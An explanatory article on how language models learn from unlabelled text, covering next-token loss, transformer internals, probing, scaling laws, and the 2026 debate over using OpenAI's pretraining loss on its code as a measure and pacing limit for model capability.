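# How language models gain abilities from unlabelled text, and how they come to relate what they read

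## How a language model learns from text that nobody has labelled

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, that could come next. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token of a document, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The network starts with random numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them slightly each time a prediction falls short. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token in the document is already the right answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

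Models trained this way can translate, write programs and pass examinations. It is much less clear how they relate two things that never appeared together in their training text, and researchers have had to design special experiments to find out.

### One sentence through training

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate", which is short enough to follow all the way.

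A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the sentence into tokens. The tokeniser for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, is typical. Its vocabulary starts with the 256 possible values of a byte and grows by merging neighbouring tokens that often occur together, so a common word ends up as a single token and a rare surname as several. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, stopped at a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If each of the four words here is one token, the model's input is "I really like" and the answers are "really like chocolate", the same text moved along by one place.

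At each place the model spreads a total probability of 1 over the whole vocabulary. Suppose it gives 0.5 to "really" after "I", 0.25 to "like" after "I really", and 0.8 to "chocolate" after "I really like". (The numbers are invented, and the last one is generous.) The error at each place is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the correct token received:

- "really": −ln 0.5 = 0.69
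- "like": −ln 0.25 = 1.39
- "chocolate": −ln 0.8 = 0.22

The mean, 0.77, is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. For a text of N predictions:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(correct token | all the tokens before it)

Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A network that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8. Because the loss is logarithmic, it penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a correct token that was given a probability of 0.01 adds a loss of 4.6. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

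Training then adjusts the network's weights. The network gives each token a score before it turns the scores into probabilities, and calculus gives a simple rule for pushing those scores up or down. Where "like" received a probability of 0.25, its score gets an upward push of 0.75, the shortfall from 1. Every other token's score gets a downward push equal to that token's probability. Working backwards from the scores, the training software finds the direction that would lower the loss for each weight and shifts the weight very slightly that way, a method called gradient descent. Each shift averages over many passages, and whatever a model learns builds up over a great many shifts. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the first GPT model, described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), on batches of 64 passages of 512 tokens, or about 33,000 predictions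 for each small step, and went through their collection of books a hundred times.

A perplexity score is hard to interpret without knowing which text the model was tested on. The largest GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 17.5 on a set of Wikipedia articles and 42.2 on the One Billion Word Benchmark. Radford and colleagues attributed the worse score partly to the benchmark's shuffled sentences, since the previous sentence then doesn't help the model predict the next one.

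### Inside the transformer

All the GPT models use the transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues made for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) still defines a layer as having the same two components, self-attention and a feed-forward network.

The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that training adjusts like any other weight. This list had 512 numbers in the original transformer and 12,288 in GPT-3. The embedding for "like" is the same wherever the word appears, so the model also needs information about the word's position.

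Attention moves information between positions. From its vector each position computes a query, a key and a value. At "like", the network compares the query with the keys of "I", "really" and "like" itself, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the three values. For all positions together:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A mask prevents each position from using later positions. Without it, a model predicting the word after "I" could copy "really" from the next position in the input. The mask lets the model make a prediction at every position in a single pass over 512 tokens, without seeing the token it is predicting.

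The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one table of weights, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second table. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this can be seen as a kind of memory, in which the first table holds patterns to match and the second holds what to add when a pattern matches. *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) takes up this idea. On Geva and colleagues' account, lower layers pick up shallow, grammatical patterns and deeper ones pick up meaning. This matters for attempts to find where a network stores a fact.

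A layer consists of attention followed by the feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to its input vector. GPT-1 has 12 layers and GPT-3 has 96, each with its own weights. By the last layer, the vector that started as "like" contains the information the network has extracted from the whole phrase, and a final softmax turns it into probabilities for the next token.

### Hidden words and next words

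A model can also learn from unlabelled text by filling gaps instead of predicting the next token. *BERT* (2018) introduced a transformer trained this way. The training software hides some tokens at random, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Given "I ___ like chocolate", a BERT model can use "chocolate" to predict "really", while a GPT model can use only the words before the gap. Using both sides helps in judging a finished sentence, but a gap-filling model has no natural way to write. A left-to-right model writes by adding its predicted token to the text and predicting again, so it does the same kind of task in use as in training.

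English text can also be predicted from right to left. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess the letters in 101-letter samples forwards and then backwards. The subject found the backward task much harder, but still got 66 letters right on the first guess, compared with 70 going forwards.

### From Shannon to GPT-4

Shannon wanted to know how much information a letter of English carries. He had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, telling them the right letter after each miss. In one passage the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters (69%) correctly, and most of the misses fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. Shannon noted that a reader could restore the passage from a sheet showing only the missed letters if an identical twin of the subject were there to repeat the correct guesses,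 so a good predictor can also be used to compress text. He estimated that a letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information when the previous hundred letters are known, compared with 4.7 bits for a letter chosen at random from 26. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (Cover and King, 1978), subjects bet on the next letter instead of guessing it. A bet shows how sure the subject is, which makes the experiment similar to the loss used to train modern language models.

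GPT-1 learned from over 7,000 unpublished books, whereas Shannon's subject had a lifetime of English to draw on. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-1 to predict the next token, then trained it further on labelled examples of each task. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. They trained GPT-2 without the labelled stage. It had 1.5 billion weights, compared with GPT-1's 117 million, and learned from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. On a test of answering questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four earlier systems, which had been trained on more than 127,000 examples.

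In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) scaled up to 175 billion weights with GPT-3. Its training collection held around 500 billion tokens. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) compares that with the roughly 6 million words an average young American child hears in a year. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size and gave few details of its training data, which OpenAI described as a mix of publicly available data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other providers. It did report that it had predicted the model's loss from much smaller models.

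In its November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI still describes its work as training a compressor on a very large body of text and then drawing out the compressor's abilities.

### What the weights hold and what the context adds

That description divides training into two stages. Pretraining is the long run of next-token prediction, and it produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, which can use sample answers, people's ratings of answers, or rewards for solving a problem. GPT-4's post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is based on raters' preferences.

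It is hard to say how much each stage contributes. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the same multiple-choice exam questions before and after the human-feedback stage, and the two versions did equally well on average. That fits Raschka's summary, in which pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives access to it. But multiple-choice questions test little more than recognition. OpenAI's post describes the two-stage picture as simplified and identifies an important gain that the loss does not measure. When a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, known as a chain of thought, its abilities rise drastically while its perplexity stays the same. One likely reason is that each token it writes becomes part of the input for later predictions. A model with 96 layers has 96 steps for any single prediction, and writing out its reasoning gives it more steps before it answers.

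A language model's knowledge from training is stored in its weights. Its context is the text it is currently processing, such as a question, a pasted document or its own reasoning so far. If a user tells GPT-4 that her dog's name is Biscuit, the model can use the name for as long as the sentence stays in the context, but its weights do not change. OpenAI writes in its report that the model "does not learn from experience". GPT-3 could pick up a small task from a few examples in its context, though Brown and colleagues left open whether it was learning something new or recognising a pattern from its training.

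Any test of how a model relates things must first distinguish between facts given in the prompt and facts learned in training. A model can connect two facts in its prompt by reading them together. Connecting two facts that it saw months apart in training is a different ability and is harder to explain.

### Why prediction can teach more than wording

A model can complete "seventeen plus twenty-six is" from memory if that sum appeared in its training text. For a sum that didn't appear, a model with a working method of addition will predict the next word more accurately than one that has learned only that a number comes next. Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss, so here it favours learning to add.

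In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to carry out tasks that appear in its training text, such as translation, because doing so improves its predictions. One of their web pages quoted a man named Burr, who hates the word "perfume" and says it sounds somewhat better in French, as "parfum". The line wasn't written to teach French, but a model that has learned some French will predict its last word better. They also argued more formally that a labelled example can be written out as a sequence of text, and that the score on the label is then one part of the score on the whole sequence. A model that predicted everything as well as possible would therefore also do the labelled task as well as possible.

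The argument is about a perfect predictor, which training does not produce. Radford and colleagues say the open question is whether training can get there in practice, and in their early experiments models learned much more slowly this way than from labels. The incentive to learn a particular fact can also be tiny. If a fact determines one token in a million, raising that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by about 0.000002. The model may well learn the fact anyway, because training adjusts the weights each time the sentence containing it appears, but an engineer watching the average loss would be unlikely to notice.

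A simpler cue often accounts for most of a model's success. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.7% right, and most of its errors were words that could have continued the sentence but could not have ended it. When the researchers filtered out words that seldom end a sentence, the score rose to 63.2%. The model had learned a lot about which words follow others, but it was not using the fact that the missing word had to end the sentence.

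The loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes and fiction. When writers repeat an error more often than its correction, the error is the better prediction.

### Four kinds of relation

To say that a model "relates" two things can mean several quite different achievements. Take the Polish town of Toruń and the river Vistula.

- *Co-occurrence.* The two names turn up on the same pages. A count of neighbouring words would be enough to pair them, without any notion of what a river is.
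- *A stated fact.* Somebody has written that Toruń stands on the Vistula. The sentence gives the kind of link as well as the pair, and a model that has learned it should be able to answer a question in different words.
- *A derived link.* One page places Toruń on the Vistula, and another mentions that the Vistula flows into the Baltic. No page adds that a bottle dropped in at Toruń could reach the Baltic. The model has to join the two.
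- *A hidden structure.* Thousands of pages mention how long it takes to travel between pairs of Polish towns, and none has a map. A map would explain all the travel times at once, though no text states it.

A model's answer alone rarely shows which of these it has used. A model that completes "Toruń stands on the" with "Vistula" may have learned the fact, or only that the two words often appear together. Ordinary web text makes this harder to tell, because hardly anyone can be sure that a particular link between two things is absent from billions of pages. Many experimenters therefore write their own training text, with invented names, and leave the link out. Others look inside the network.

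### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to estimate some quantity from the internal activity of a large one. To look for the map of Poland, they would record the network's vectors for eighty towns, fit a simple formula that converts a vector into latitude and longitude, and test it on twenty other towns. If it locates those twenty accurately, the vectors contain the towns' positions in a form that a simple formula can extract.

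*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes several problems with probing. An accuracy of 87.8% means nothing without a comparison, and a probe can extract a surprising amount even from a network with random weights. The probe may also do the learning itself, a warning that *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) repeats for large probes in particular. Belinkov describes Hewitt and Liang's remedy of training the same probe again on scrambled labels, where only memorising can help. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence. Linear probes tend to pass this check, while more flexible ones often fail it.

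Even with a good probe and good controls, the main doubt is whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov cites experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues built training data that made a certain property useless for the task. Their probes sometimes found the property in the network anyway.

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by intervening, which means changing the model's internal activity and observing the output. With the map, they would shift Toruń's vector in the direction that the probe associates with south and ask again how long the trip to Gdańsk, on the northern coast, takes. If the travel time increases by about the right amount while unrelated answers stay the same, the model is using something that works like a position. If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use, or the model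 may keep a second copy of it elsewhere.

Interventions can also mislead. A crude change can put the network into a state that no real text would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Experiments are more convincing when researchers predict the exact new answer beforehand, because random damage seldom produces the specific wrong answer they predicted.

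## GPT-4 and OpenAI's record of prediction error

A laboratory can't repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's many times to find the best settings. OpenAI gave this as its main reason for wanting methods that behave the same way at every scale, so that its engineers could make choices on small models and apply them to the large one. This approach works for the loss because the loss falls very regularly as a model grows and trains on more text. A formula that describes this fall is called a scaling law.

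### Model size against amount of text

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues described the regularity in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers of widely different sizes and found that, with ample text and training time, the loss followed a power law in the number of weights:

L(N) = (k / N)^0.076

N is the number of weights and k is a constant. The exponent is very small. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and a model ten times as large has 0.84 times the loss. The next tenfold increase brings the same proportional gain, so the law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and for computation. (Why the exponents have the values they do is a separate question, and there are several competing theories.)

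Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, a laboratory can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

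Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They thought the earlier team had underrated text, partly because it had not adjusted its training schedule to the length of each run. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that covers size and text together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since even a perfect predictor can't know for certain what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the cost of having a finite model, and B/D^b is the cost of having finite text. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives:

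L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher took about as much computation to train as Chinchilla, but it had 280 billion weights and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99, which is worse than Chinchilla's even though Gopher is four times the size. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing model size and training text in equal proportion, which made the supply of text a separate limit on training.

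The DeepMind team's constants held up less well than its advice. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from the published charts, refitted the same formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They also pointed out that the original error bars were implausibly narrow, because such precision would have required over 600,000 training runs and the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500.

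The two fits give different results for Chinchilla itself. If a model has the best split between size and text, 1% more weights should lower its loss as much as 1% more tokens, because both take the same extra compute. With the original constants, 1% more weights would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.00028 and 1% more tokens would lower it by 0.00046, so Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the new constants, either change would lower the loss by about 0.00028. This implies that the split was about right, which agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to choose the model's size.

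The predicted loss for Chinchilla barely changes, from 1.94 to 1.97, but E, the formula's estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach, rises from 1.69 to 1.82. So a formula can fit existing models and still estimate that minimum poorly.

### Forecasting GPT-4

For GPT-4, OpenAI used a formula with computation, C, as its only variable:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows, and c is the floor. OpenAI fitted the formula to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4, using "at most 10,000x less compute". The phrase is ambiguous, but OpenAI presumably means that the largest of these models used no more than about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any early results from that run. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, which it had kept out of the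 training data.

In an extrapolation this long, a small error in the exponent b can matter a lot. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a small model has a loss of 1.50, the floor is 0.50 and b is −0.10. Using ten thousand times the computation multiplies the part above the floor by 10^−0.4, or 0.40, so the forecast is 0.90. If b is really −0.09, the loss will be 0.94. On OpenAI's later figures, that error of 0.04 would be half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

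OpenAI says its forecast was highly accurate, and its chart shows GPT-4 falling on the predicted curve. The company does not give the constants or the size of the error, so outsiders can judge the accuracy only from the chart. The forecast also assumed that the same method would be used with far more computation, so it could not have allowed for a better method.

Forecasting what GPT-4 would be able to do was harder. OpenAI tried it with HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions. This time the small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. For each problem OpenAI estimated the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that worked, and found that the logarithms of the pass rates roughly followed a power law:

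−average of log(pass rate) = αC^−k

If a small model typically solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, the left side is 2.30. If k is 0.1 (again an invented value), using a thousand times as much computation halves that to 1.15, a pass rate of about 32%. A smooth change in the logarithm can therefore mean a large change in how often a program works.

OpenAI recorded its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method requires every small model to solve a problem at least once in a large number of attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It therefore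 can't predict success on problems that small models never solve. An ability might seem to appear suddenly on such problems, though researchers dispute how sudden these changes really are.

Some trends change direction. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision at the time, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Accuracy on this task had fallen as models got larger, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail, but it did well.

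GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were uneven across the exams in OpenAI's report. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% and GPT-4 around the top 10%. On the essay section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, both scored 4 out of 6. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, GPT-4 got 30 points out of 150, six fewer than GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the models after post-training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, knowing GPT-4's loss in advance would not have been enough to predict which of these exams it would pass.

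### Thirteen models on the same code

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5, again measured on its own code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave three values in the text: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model. The later model was the first to produce groundbreaking results on the open mathematics problems OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year.

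The inverse of the perplexity is the average probability that a model gave the correct token, which was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model. This is a geometric average, obtained by multiplying the probabilities together and taking a root, so a few very bad predictions lower it a lot. These figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which is for a different kind of text with a different tokeniser, and code is more repetitive than prose.

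The later model had started to solve open problems, though the average rose only from 40% to 47%. A small rise in the average can reflect a large gain in ability because many tokens in a program are nearly certain, such as a closing bracket or a name that appeared one line earlier. Real code doesn't divide neatly into easy and hard tokens, but suppose that four-fifths of the tokens are so easy that they add nothing to the loss. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 then comes entirely from the other fifth, at 4.55 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 1%. At a loss of 0.76, the same tokens get about 2.2%, roughly twice the probability.

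Dividing each model's loss on the company's code by ln 2 gives the number of bits per token the model would need to compress that code. GPT-4 needed 1.31 bits and the later model needed 1.10, so a file compressed with the later model would be about a sixth shorter.

Most of that progress came late. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published an analysis of the 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It describes a fit of two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. Before the break the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the slower rate and about one at the faster rate.

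Thirteen points are not many for estimating two slopes and the date of the break between them. The steep line also can't continue for long, because a loss of 0.76 that fell by 0.156 a year would reach zero in under five years, and no model can predict every token with certainty.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi noted that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. He thought pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

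Raschka takes the same chart as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued. He is right about the period as a whole, since the loss is now well below GPT-4's. But anyone looking at this measure in late 2025 would have had good reason to think that pretraining had stalled.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and to investment in computing, and less to AI systems that help develop their successors. However, it says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

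In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks that ordinary catching up would explain most of the jump. gw says OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then around March 2026 trained a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI also had unused computing power. gw counts five or six months between Spud and the next big improvement, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for a second step. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, without claiming that it is certain, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

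The two accounts overlap but lead to different predictions. A laboratory can clear a backlog only once, so if gw is right, the fall should slow when OpenAI has used up its spare ideas and chips. If AI systems are increasingly contributing to the design of pretraining, the fall could continue or get steeper. Pachocki considers that possible, and says that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, similar to the sudden run of mathematical results, could come as soon as 2027.

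The published chart plots the loss against the date, so it can't show whether OpenAI used more computation or found better methods. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against the computation used in training. If the models of 2026 lay on an extension of the curve through the earlier ones, OpenAI would simply have used more computation. If they lay well below that curve, it would have found better methods, though the chart still wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had found them.

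### Whether the measurement is sound

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, according to thezvi, who doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI reportedly admits to having only a small amount of held-out data, which makes the measurements noisy. But OpenAI tested all the models on the same data, so an unusually difficult file would raise every model's loss. Much of the noise would therefore cancel out when comparing two models, and noise alone is unlikely to explain a sustained fall in loss.

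A change in the training data is a more plausible source of distortion. If OpenAI put more code into its training text, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on novels or newspapers, and the chart would exaggerate the general improvement. Raschka lists the share of code among the unglamorous decisions that may still bring gains. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general abilities. It suggests that general text would allow a fairer comparison with modern models, but it published the figures for code because it relies on those most.

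Losses are also hard to compare between models with different tokenisers, because the loss is an average per token. Suppose a model gives the word "chocolate" a probability of 0.2. If the word is one token, the loss is 1.61. If another tokeniser splits the word in two, a model might give 0.25 to the first piece and 0.8 to the second. The whole word still has a probability of 0.2, but the average loss per token is 0.80, which is half as much for an equally good prediction.

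OpenAI used the same tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but changed it with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokeniser cut the same code into 3% fewer tokens, a model with GPT-4's skill would score 0.94 instead of 0.91. That difference equals more than a year of progress at the slow rate seen after GPT-4, so the later models may have improved more than the chart shows. A new tokeniser can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again then.

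Microsoft made the only direct comparison between companies. In a post reproduced by thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, or an average probability of 44%. The figures are comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the test and its model has the same tokeniser as OpenAI's. Suleyman put the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 releases. For companies with different tokenisers, he suggested bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. For "chocolate", this gives 0.26 with either tokeniser.

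Microsoft's figure makes it less likely that OpenAI's numbers are specific to its own models. But it is only one data point and provides no evidence about the slope of the steep line.

OpenAI says that it doesn't know how unpredictable its code is, and this unpredictability sets a floor below which no model can reduce the error. Without that number, nobody can judge how much of the avoidable error its models have removed. If the floor were 0.60, GPT-4 would have been 0.31 above it and the mathematics model, at 0.76, only 0.16 above, so nearly half of the avoidable error would have gone. With a floor of 0.30, only a quarter would have gone. Estimating the floor from a fitted curve is risky, because two fits to the Chinchilla data gave floors that differ by 0.13, almost as much as the fall from GPT-4 to the mathematics model. OpenAI expects progress on the measure to slow near the floor while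 each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. That may well be true, but it also means that a slowing curve could accompany either large gains in intelligence or stagnation.

### Loss as a measure of ability

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, defined partly by the loss, and not go past each one until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. Such limits make sense only if the loss tracks what models can do.

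The best evidence on this came from Anthropic two weeks later, when Jared Kaplan published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, called the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He considers it inadequate as the sole basis for a limit, because it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

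*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Kaplan's post, gives the figures he used to make his case. He compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Average probability | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
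| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 extensively with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as one another, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

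The table also provides some support for Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not reasoning models, so their post-training is more alike, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. The numbers are consistent with better pretraining and better post-training each adding to ability, and with the loss measuring only the improvement from pretraining, but four models are very little evidence.

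According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was flat at the time, so it did not reflect this speed-up, the biggest change of those years. The blogger nostalgebraist argues on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments he started in 2024, that the speed-up was at first specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar one only in late 2025, and he suspects that large-scale reasoning training reached them later.

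Developers could also manipulate the loss if there were a limit on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z zero probability, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might find it harder to judge an odd tokeniser or a training objective other than next-token prediction. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome the limit as one measure among several.

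This record doesn't show whether a lower loss causes new abilities. The connection looks close in OpenAI's account of the mathematical results, which began when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. But thezvi points out that everything about these models tends to improve over time, so the loss would fall as abilities improved even if the link between them were weak. A new model also differs from the previous one in more than its loss. OpenAI matched the abilities to the loss values afterwards, and says it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at those values.

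Real skill at programming helps a model predict code, so the two are probably causally linked, but the average loss doesn't show whether the improvement came from that skill. A model could also lower its loss on OpenAI's code by learning the habits of the company's programmers, or by remembering more of the public software they use.

A prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence. Pachocki predicts that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the average probability of the correct token reaches 50%. But he says he doesn't know what those abilities will be, which makes the prediction hard to test. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base may allow a better test. If it and the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol really have about the same loss, researchers could give both the same post-training and compare what they can do. Large differences in ability would count against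 using the loss as a general measure of intelligence.

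## Why prediction error falls as a power law

The scaling laws behind the GPT-4 forecast are curves fitted to measurements. They do not explain why the loss follows a power law, or why Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.095 for the amount of text while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.28. The exponent matters because it determines how much a laboratory gains from more text. Understanding where it comes from might also help researchers tell whether a better method could raise it.

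Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponent from two measurable properties of the text. Their theory applies when the model is large enough, and trained for long enough, that only the amount of text limits its performance.

### The derivation

In a children's story, the word "princess" makes "castle" more likely a few words later. To measure this, count how often the two words occur n places apart and subtract how often they would do so by chance. Repeating this for every pair of tokens gives a large table, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the table's largest singular value to measure the strongest correlation at that distance. The correlation fades with distance roughly as a power law:

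strength at distance n ∝ n^(−β)

A model has to learn these correlations from a limited sample of P training tokens. Frequencies estimated from P samples have a random error of about 1/√P, for the same reason that a larger opinion poll is more accurate. Leaving out constants, the error is 0.001 for a million tokens and 0.0001 for a hundred million. A correlation of strength 0.0005 would be lost in the noise of the smaller text but visible in the larger one. Tokens n places back therefore become useful when

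n^(−β) > P^(−1/2), which means P > n^(2β)

Solving for n gives the greatest usable distance, or horizon:

n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The other property is how much a longer context helps. Let H(n) be the uncertainty about the next token that remains for a perfect predictor who knows the n tokens before it. As n grows, H(n) falls towards a floor, H(∞), which no amount of context can remove:

H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

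This is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis, which the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed in 1990 after reanalysing Shannon's guessing experiments. A model trained on P tokens can use context only up to n*(P), so substituting the horizon for n gives the scaling law:

loss − H(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within its horizon well. If its remaining error there falls as P^(−δ), with δ smaller than γ/(2β), this slower process dominates and the exponent is δ. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to happen in shallow networks, which would need far too many examples to handle long contexts.

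### The test on two small collections

The team trained models from scratch on subsets of TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). Most of the models were similar to GPT-2. The largest had 600 million weights. The team also checked whether larger models would lower the loss.

Counting pairs of tokens gives β, but counting doesn't work for γ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Cagnetta and colleagues instead measured how the loss of the model trained on the most text fell as the context got longer. Models of several designs gave similar curves, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

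| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β (fading of correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ (benefit of longer context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points on the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all points fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

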